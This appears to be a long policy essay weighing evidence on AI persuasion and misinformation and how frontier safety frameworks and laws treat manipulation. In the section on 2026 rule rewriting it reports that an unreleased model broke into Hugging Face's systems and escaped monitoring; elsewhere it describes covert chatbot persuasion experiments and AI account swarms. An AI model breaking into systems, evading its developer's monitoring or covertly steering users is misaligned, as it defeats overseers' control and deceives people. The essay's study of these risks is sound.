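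These people mostly seek it out. Many viewers of extremist YouTube channels subscribe to them or follow links from fringe sites. These viewers are also more likely than others to have previously expressed racial resentment or hostility to women. Only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's algorithmic recommendations led to videos from such channels. David Rothschild, one of the review's authors, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people very rarely come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

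This is a problem for the claim, represented by the first arrow in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, that recommender systems draw ordinary users towards anger and falsehood. In a large experiment, some Facebook and Instagram users spent three months with a chronological feed. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithmic feed, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that a longer experiment might find an effect.

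### Symptom or cause

If people seek out falsehoods that suit what they already feel, misinformation may be a symptom of distrust and hatred. Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that affective polarisation predicts which media they use, rather than the reverse. In an experiment, Americans who stopped using Facebook became less polarised in their views on issues, but their dislike of the other party did not measurably change. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook came to think worse of people outside their own group.

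Conflict among political elites produces misinformation too. Fact-checkers interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* warn against concentrating on Russia, because domestic actors often run the most viral and damaging campaigns. Simon and Altay quote the Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur: "We didn't need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections." Kapur said politicians supplied plenty of it. On this view, a party adopts a false story because it helps in a struggle for power, so exposing the story does nothing to end the struggle.

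Even if misinformation is a symptom of distrust, it can also deepen that distrust. A distrustful person may turn to a conspiracy website that leaves them more distrustful, which is the kind of loop Bales describes. Budak and colleagues also accept that false claims from politicians, spread through the mainstream media, can be harmful. The point about elites does make AI look less important, because a president who wants to lie about a neighbouring country can already do so on television.

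### What averages leave out

Elections are a favourable test for the sceptics because every vote counts equally. Suppose a disinformation campaign has no effect on almost all of a country's 300 million people but persuades one in ten million to do something terrible. Those thirty people could do a great deal of damage, even though no survey would detect them and no election result would change.

Berger (2024) complained that Budak and colleagues refute only "three very specific claims", which does not show that misinformation is harmless to everyone. Budak and colleagues say that the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers, and they cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. Misinformation, some of it involving AI, has also led to a growing number of violent threats against American election officials, according to Larry Norden of the Brennan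 Center, which works with those officials (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

The sceptics would probably answer that such people were already extremists and had plenty to read before AI, so its marginal effect on them is small. This is a good answer about their beliefs but a weaker one about their actions, because many people hold violent opinions for years without acting on them, and data on who saw what cannot show why a few eventually act.

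The demand-side argument hardly applies to the risk of misleading officials. Voters can ignore politics, so their limited attention protects them from a flood of fakes, most of which they never look at. Limited attention makes intelligence analysts more vulnerable, because they have to read what comes in and every fake they check takes time away from a real report. In the essay that Drollette introduces, Lin warns that AI could overload analysts and shorten the time available for decisions.

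Simon and Altay would probably reply that professionals check sources. People trust a poor phone video from the BBC more than a perfect one from a stranger, and investigators can compare footage from other angles or ask witnesses. These checks work if the government can wait for the results.

A leader may also misjudge what the public thinks. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had supposedly bought. For each of 11 stories, they counted posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy together with a telltale word, such as "yacht", before and after the story appeared. They explain in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026) that an average of about 8 per cent of all talk about Zelenskyy in the following week concerned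 the invented story. Linvill argues that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because policymakers may take the talk as evidence of what people believe. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan add in *Can AI persuade us?* that networks of AI-run accounts could create a false appearance of widespread agreement.

A sceptic could reply that keyword counts include posts mocking the yacht story, and that the campaign relied on human influencers to spread its stories. Posts on X are also not direct evidence of what any policymaker concluded.

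The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, as they admit. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extreme content, partly because platforms do less to remove it. In 2020, only 13 per cent of the time Facebook spent moderating false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) gives the sceptics some support from a country at war. It reports few AI deepfakes in Sudanese feeds compared with traditional disinformation, and treats people's readiness to accept whatever suits their side as a bigger problem. That suggests AI was not the main source of falsehood in Sudan, though the falsehoods may still have done harm.

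Much of the evidence is also older than current AI. In 2025, Simon and Altay wrote that AI could hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, and that about 7 per cent of people used it to get news. In October 2026, a video linked to Russia and probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated falsehoods from the video. Someone who would have ignored the video might believe the same claims from an AI tool.

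Newer persuasion experiments have also found larger effects, including shifts of about ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Sceptics can still reply that experiments guarantee participants' attention, which a propagandist would have to win. That reply weakens as more people choose to ask chatbots political questions, because nobody then has to pay to reach them.

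## The case for judging AI by its direct routes to catastrophe

Someone can believe that AI-made lies do serious damage and still want to keep them out of the rules meant to prevent catastrophes. On this view, those rules should cover only harms that are severe, that a developer can test for before releasing a model, and that investigators could trace to that model afterwards. People who hold this view would therefore include help with making a virus but leave a slow loss of trust in government to election law, media regulation and AI companies' terms of service.

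OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed version of the view in practice. It sets out how the maker of ChatGPT handles models that could do "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
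2. *Measurable*: tests of a model can closely follow its potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could realistically pass the threshold.
4. *Net new*: people could not already do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it from following.

OpenAI decided that three capabilities qualify: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level must also have them during development.

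### Reasons for narrow rules

One reason is that some dangers are much easier to test for than others. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions about solving laboratory problems. Experts can mark the answers right or wrong. Tests of persuasion can't be marked this way, because the effect of an argument depends on who hears it and what else they have heard. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released and more ambivalent than help with weapons or hacking.

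The difficulty of testing persuasion is a better argument for not tracking it than its potential for both good and harm. The skill used to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory might also be used to talk someone into one, but biological knowledge can likewise help both terrorists and vaccine researchers, and OpenAI still tracks biology.

Responsibility is also clearer when the pathway is direct. If a terrorist follows a chatbot's instructions, the chat log may record what the chatbot contributed, and the developer can train the next model to refuse. In the story of the forged border video, a crowd, an intelligence service, a cabinet and an enemy general all act between the model's output and the deaths. Any of them might have prevented the war, and it is unclear what the developer should have done differently, apart from making forgery harder.

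OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. A safety team that also has to assess every way a chatbot might make society worse will have less time for engineered pandemics. Ord similarly worries that almost anything people care about can pass for a risk factor.

Finally, rules on persuasion could become rules on speech. Anyone who fails a model for persuading people has to decide which changes of mind are harmful. A chatbot that turns thousands of people against a war changes beliefs on a high-stakes subject as much as one that turns them in favour of it. A government that could block models on these grounds might block the arguments it dislikes. This danger is greatest for laws and much smaller for tests that a company runs on its own products. It is also smaller for rules on forgery, because whether a video of a massacre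 is fake doesn't depend on one's view of the war.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act on their own, and graded each on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion. It gave three reasons: its other policies already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria. OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and investigate misuse.

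OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion fails. The answer depends on the pathway:

| Criterion | Chatbots slowly polarise a country | A forged video starts a war |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, though the later links are uncertain | Yes |
| Measurable | Poorly, because a test of one model says little about a country ten years later | Partly, because testers can see whether analysts mistake the model's videos for real ones |
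| Severe | Only if the division leads to something like a war | Yes |
| Net new | Doubtful, since bitter division is much older than AI | Perhaps: forgery is old, but OpenAI also counts a large fall in cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not, since people have years to respond | Yes, once the shooting starts |

Slow polarisation is a weak candidate for inclusion, as OpenAI's decision implies, but a forged video during a crisis is a fairly strong one. OpenAI treated persuasion as a single category and so excluded both, although the case for excluding the crisis pathway is much weaker.

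The stated reasons explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the main list, but not why persuasion is also missing from the framework's second list, "Research Categories". That list is for capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to it in the same revision.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that OpenAI's framework no longer covered persuasion. Mowshowitz did not accept that the need for a response from society excused OpenAI, and thought that defending only against dangers one can lay out in detail was "doomed". The latter remark was mainly about AI systems acting on their own, but it applies equally to indirect pathways, whose details are hard to predict. A supporter of narrow rules could answer that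 a company has to start with the dangers it can describe, since it can't design a test for the others.

Other critics spoke to Goldman and Kahn. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. That may be true, but the framework covers harm to thousands of people, not danger to a vulnerable individual. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies give a risk lower priority just as their systems begin to approach it.

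Instead of testing before release, OpenAI relies heavily on catching misuse afterwards. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. Banning accounts can disrupt a campaign that runs for months, but it does little about a forgery that needs only one night to work, and nothing about propagandists who run a downloadable model on their own computers.

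### The rewriting of 2026

OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, but for other reasons. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

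Supporters of narrow rules can fairly call this a success. OpenAI had defined a dangerous level of ability in advance, and when evidence suggested that a model might have reached it, the company took expensive action within weeks. A company probably wouldn't stop work because its chatbot might be making voters slightly angrier. But the Hugging Face incident also shows that developers can misjudge a capability they know how to test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

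The rewrite does not appear to have restored persuasion. The August announcement promised a framework based on monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security, and did not mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to place Astra at the Critical level for hacking. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on new rules for documenting that a training run is safe. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had headings on containing models during research, testing their alignment, preventing misuse and responding to incidents, but none on persuasion.

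OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 similarly separates deepfakes, which it puts under "AI resilience in a changing world", from the safety of the company's most advanced models.

### Would California's law cover a war started by disinformation?

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on or use of an advanced model would play a significant part in killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or in destroying property worth over $1 billion.

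However many people die, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human involvement, and evading the control of its developer or user.

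Suppose the war over the border video kills two million people, 40,000 times the law's threshold. A court might accept that the video contributed materially to the deaths. But the model gave no help with a weapon, and it made the video because a person asked it to, so it neither acted alone nor escaped anyone's control. The war would therefore fall outside the law's definition.

Small changes to the story could bring the war under SB 53. If an AI agent had hacked a news agency without human supervision to publish the video, the hacking would count as a cyberattack. The state would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable and that the model contributed materially. In the story of the secret weapons programme, the law's definition would cover a model that gave the scientists expert help with the virus, but not one that forged the laboratory records. SB 53 follows the distinction between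 direct and indirect pathways quite closely.

SB 53 gives the developer no duty to plan for the forgery. Defenders of the law could reply that other laws can punish the forger, but only if someone finds the forger in time. New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed, would have been narrower, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Most forged videos don't start wars, so it would be very hard to call a war the probable consequence of making a video generator.

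### Rules that do cover manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "Critical Capability Level" (Google DeepMind, 2025). At such a level of ability, a model may pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", and large-scale harm could reasonably result.

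To find out how close a model is, the company tests it on people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first record what each participant thinks about a subject. They then randomly assign participants to material that involves no AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model given less explicit instructions. Afterwards they measure the participants' attitudes again and give them a chance to act on what they now believe. The researchers assess both efficacy (how well the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

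The group that sees no AI is especially useful because it lets the researchers estimate AI's marginal effect, at least on one person in one conversation. But the experiment tests only the first link, which is whether a model can change someone's mind about, say, an investment or a policy.

The threshold is also vague. The definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shift of five or fifty percentage points would count. OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons are also stated in words, but a test of whether a beginner could make a known pathogen has a fairly clear pass mark. Google DeepMind itself called the manipulation level "exploratory" in March 2026.

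The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack. This version still lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and hacking. The framework now also has "Tracked Capability Levels", which are meant to catch significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level.

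The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to more companies. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When the Code was a draft, some Members of the European Parliament complained that it had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn reported. The final Code includes harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories have to assess, but lets each signatory set its own levels of risk.

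To comply with the Code and with SB 53, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Oddly, OpenAI's other framework leaves persuasion out.

So far the difference is small in practice. The May document describes three tiers of risk each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", the same word Google DeepMind used, and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A developer can thus acknowledge the risk under the Code without naming any result that would stop a release.

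### Whether a harm must be traceable to one model

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both already accept some indirect risks, so the disagreement is not over whether such risks count. OpenAI tracks AI that speeds up AI research because new dangers might then arrive faster than anyone could control them. Google DeepMind describes the same ability as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" that could reduce society's capacity to manage AI. Faster research does not kill anyone directly, but from a developer's point of view it has an advantage over persuasion, because the company can measure in-house how much a particular model speeds up the work.

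The two sides mainly disagree about whether an effect must be traceable to one model before its developer has to act. Suppose a regulator intervenes against any model that raises the yearly chance of a war by at least 1 per cent of its present value. Ten companies release chatbots that each raise it by half a per cent. The regulator allows all ten, although together they raise the chance of war by about 5 per cent. Google DeepMind's manipulation test would not solve this problem either, because it examines one model at a time.

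People who want developers to act anyway can point out that governments make factories fit filters without first proving whose smoke gave which patient a lung disease. Supporters of narrow rules can reasonably reply that scientists know roughly how much harm a tonne of soot does, while nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots and war. Without one, a developer told to reduce its contribution could never know when it had done enough, and a regulator could demand almost anything.

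The amount of evidence needed before a developer is required to act should probably depend on the action. Blocking a model deprives millions of people of something useful, so it is reasonable to ask first for good evidence against that model. Attaching a record of origin to generated videos is a much smaller burden. OpenAI already sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the body behind the Content Credentials standard, and has supported state legislation on such records.

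Insisting on traceability also creates a bad incentive, since developers partly control how traceable their models are. If a company has to act only once someone has connected a forgery to its model, it benefits from leaving its videos unmarked, because that makes forgeries harder to trace.

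## Whether AI changes beliefs at scale

Every indirect pathway begins with AI changing what people believe or do. Researchers have tested this in experiments with more than 100,000 people. A chatbot can change many people's minds when they set out to argue with it, but it changes far fewer in ordinary use. The main experiments did not measure whether chatbots make people hate each other.

### What one conversation can do

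In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion about 9 points more than in the comparison group. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

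A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the same for tailoring. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding a view, added less than half a point on average. Tailoring propaganda to each reader, which is central to Kasirzadeh's scenario, has so far made it little more persuasive.

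Facts, or claims that looked like facts, made a much bigger difference. Models told to focus on information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. A propagandist with modest equipment could do the same, and no AI company could stop them by banning their account, because the model would run on their own computer.

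The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 16 points, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Such a chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them false. But lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that just gave many facts. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so even a chatbot arguing for a sensible policy could leave people misinformed.

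Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 people to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or one arguing for Donald Trump. Three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). These changes are small, but Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. In experiments with 19,145 people, recent models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language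 Models*).

Lin and colleagues then repeated their experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Opposition voters in these two countries shifted by about ten points. Views on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs shifted by a similar amount, perhaps because few voters had thought much about it.

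### AI against expert persuaders

A persuasive chatbot adds little if a human could persuade people just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The study included nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A comparison group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

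| Persuader | How many | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the subjects | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Eight hours of paid research on subjects they had chosen | 8.3 |
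| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Several leading models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

AI won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived immediately, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers forced AI to write short messages at human speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied.

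AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the comparison group, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier conversation also did not detectably increase the share participants gave of a new £1 bonus offered after about four and a half months.

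The gap of about six points between AI and a professional canvasser probably understates the marginal effect of AI. Canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour. Most voters will never get fifteen minutes with one, so for them the alternative to a persuasive chatbot is usually no conversation. AI's effect at scale then depends on how many people would talk to the chatbot.

### Why the effect shrinks in ordinary life

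*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to talk to a chatbot, so they test only the second. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both steps.

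Researchers built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent the first four weeks getting comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary version had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

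Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while one conversation of open persuasion moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth the size of the open one.

The figure of 21 counts people who crossed over into support, so it isn't directly comparable with the smaller figures from the earlier experiments. On the researchers' five-point scale, the open conversation moved the average answer by 0.49, or about 12 per cent of the scale's length. That is close to the 13 points that AI achieved against the debaters, so the experiments give fairly similar estimates of how much an open conversation can change people's views.

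The covert chatbot failed partly because it rarely had an opportunity to argue about basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money, but after five weeks only a third of participants had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent of participants still never encountered an argument. Across the whole treatment group, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations.

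The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap, because people who received one moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The comparison also somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, since the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while a covert remark might be weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect did look larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, though this comparison can't establish cause.

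These results are some evidence against the idea that small influences add up. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no sign that the effect grew. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

A company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade people, but they would notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, which drew public attention at once. Users in the experiment found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were a little less willing to keep using it.

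Covert persuasion may work even less well outside the study, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views. But it could also work better, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to persuade, or bias the sources it searches. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

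The average change of opinion in a country is roughly the share of people who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by its effect on them. If one voter in twenty has a conversation like those in the 2026 contests, with an effect of 12.9 points, the average moves by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points, at first and by about 0.1 points some months later. To move the average by 5 points, even briefly, a campaign would need nearly 40 per cent of the country to have such a conversation. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. Velez and colleagues also point out that people who raise politics tend to have the firmest opinions.

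Opponents can use chatbots too. In the American election experiment, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots each persuaded people, so if both parties had used them widely, much of the effect would have cancelled out. A government that controls both the press and the main chatbot would not face that competition, but none of these experiments took place under such a government.

Fading is also more reassuring about some routes to war than others. It makes it hard to keep a population hostile for years through occasional conversations. But a border standoff may be over in a week, before much of the fading has happened. During the standoff, people may ask chatbots about the dispute without being paid to, and an experiment on basic income can't show how they would respond.

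### AI in real influence operations

Propagandists have adopted AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared one Russian operation's work before and after it began using AI. The operation's website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet and helped spread a false story that Zelenskyy had bought yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, including members of Congress.

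Until September 2023, DC Weekly mostly copied articles word for word from partisan and Russian state outlets. It then started rewriting other outlets' articles with GPT-3. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the notes GPT-3 had written to them, including one explaining that an article took "a cynical tone when discussing the US government".

The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change to find out whether quality had suffered. Both sets made readers agree more with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible either way.

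This is good evidence that AI made propaganda cheaper to produce without making it noticeably worse. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the site, such as in its staffing, and they did not measure how many real readers the extra articles reached or persuaded. The demand-side argument applies here, since publishing 2.4 times as much doesn't make people read 2.4 times as much. Most of the rewritten articles served to make the site look like a newspaper, so that an invented story about yachts would look like news.

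Other operations have used AI less impressively. In 2025 the analytics company Graphika examined nine influence operations, some linked to the Chinese and Russian governments, and found that all nine used AI, often badly (NBC News, 2025, *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'*). Between March and June that year, OpenAI broke up four operations linked to China. Operatives in one of them had ChatGPT write comments attacking a Taiwanese game about defeating the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash (The Diplomat, 2025, *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*).

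Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make political content or defend against it. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes had obscured more ordinary uses of AI, whose main attraction was efficiency. Lower costs may also bring in new propagandists. An investigator at the company Alethea told Axios that many more firms could now offer influence campaigns as a service (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

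The most alarming claims concern operations that may not exist yet. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes "swarms" of AI-run accounts. Older automated accounts repeated one script, whereas a swarm would consist of thousands of fake personas that remember past conversations, join communities, test different messages and adopt whichever works best, with little human direction.

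Some of what the article describes has already happened. Fabricated news outlets exist, and language models have changed strongly held beliefs in experiments. The article also reports evidence against large effects. One per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the Internet Research Agency's posts on the site in 2016, and the posts had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Field experiments have found at most modest changes in attitude.

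The claimed effects of swarms on society are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to create a false impression of majority opinion within days, keep communities apart by feeding each its own version of events, and harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life. They also expect swarms to fill the web with invented chatter that later AI models would learn from. In October 2026, Schroeder and Badji wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

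The persuasion experiments can't show whether these forecasts are right, because they test one chatbot making an argument, whereas a swarm would work mainly by making a view look popular. A villager who ignores a stranger's arguments about the neighbouring ethnic group might still be influenced if everyone in the village's online group seemed to agree with the stranger.

### AI that corrects false beliefs

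Chatbots' skill at persuasion makes them good at correcting errors as well as spreading propaganda. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered with evidence specific to those reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth compared with people who discussed something unrelated, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Perhaps nobody had ever had the patience to answer all of these believers' points, which would explain why many people assumed evidence couldn't change their minds.

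Later experiments support the result. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average, about 13 times the effect of their own covert chatbot. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so researchers can use it to compare studies with different scales. Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on a special trust in machines.

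Distrust can still make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk Americans out of misconceptions about economics. It persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. A politician who doesn't want AI to correct his supporters may therefore only need to convince them that it is biased against them.

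Like propagandists, chatbots meant to correct false beliefs have trouble reaching people, because the firmest believers may never ask them anything. Their advantage is that some people ask chatbots whether a story is true, and social media users now bring them into public arguments to check claims. A chatbot can therefore correct a false story while a reader is still in doubt, but it can also mislead that reader if it has picked up the falsehood, as AI tools did with the fake accusation against James Talarico.

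In a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues showed that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The overall effect on false belief therefore depends on who runs the chatbots people use and how accurate those chatbots are. False beliefs could become less common if most people consult fairly accurate commercial chatbots, even if propagandists use AI heavily.

### Hatred and support for violence

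All these experiments measured opinions on policies and candidates, belief in conspiracy theories, or small actions such as giving to charity. The routes to war that go through the public depend on other attitudes, such as hatred of an enemy or willingness to support an attack. None of the main experiments reports an effect on affective polarisation or support for violence.

Inferring these effects from the ones researchers have measured would be risky. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but across their experiments they found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. If a chatbot's effect on opinions is a poor predictor of whether people will sign a petition, it is an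 even poorer predictor of whether they will join a mob.

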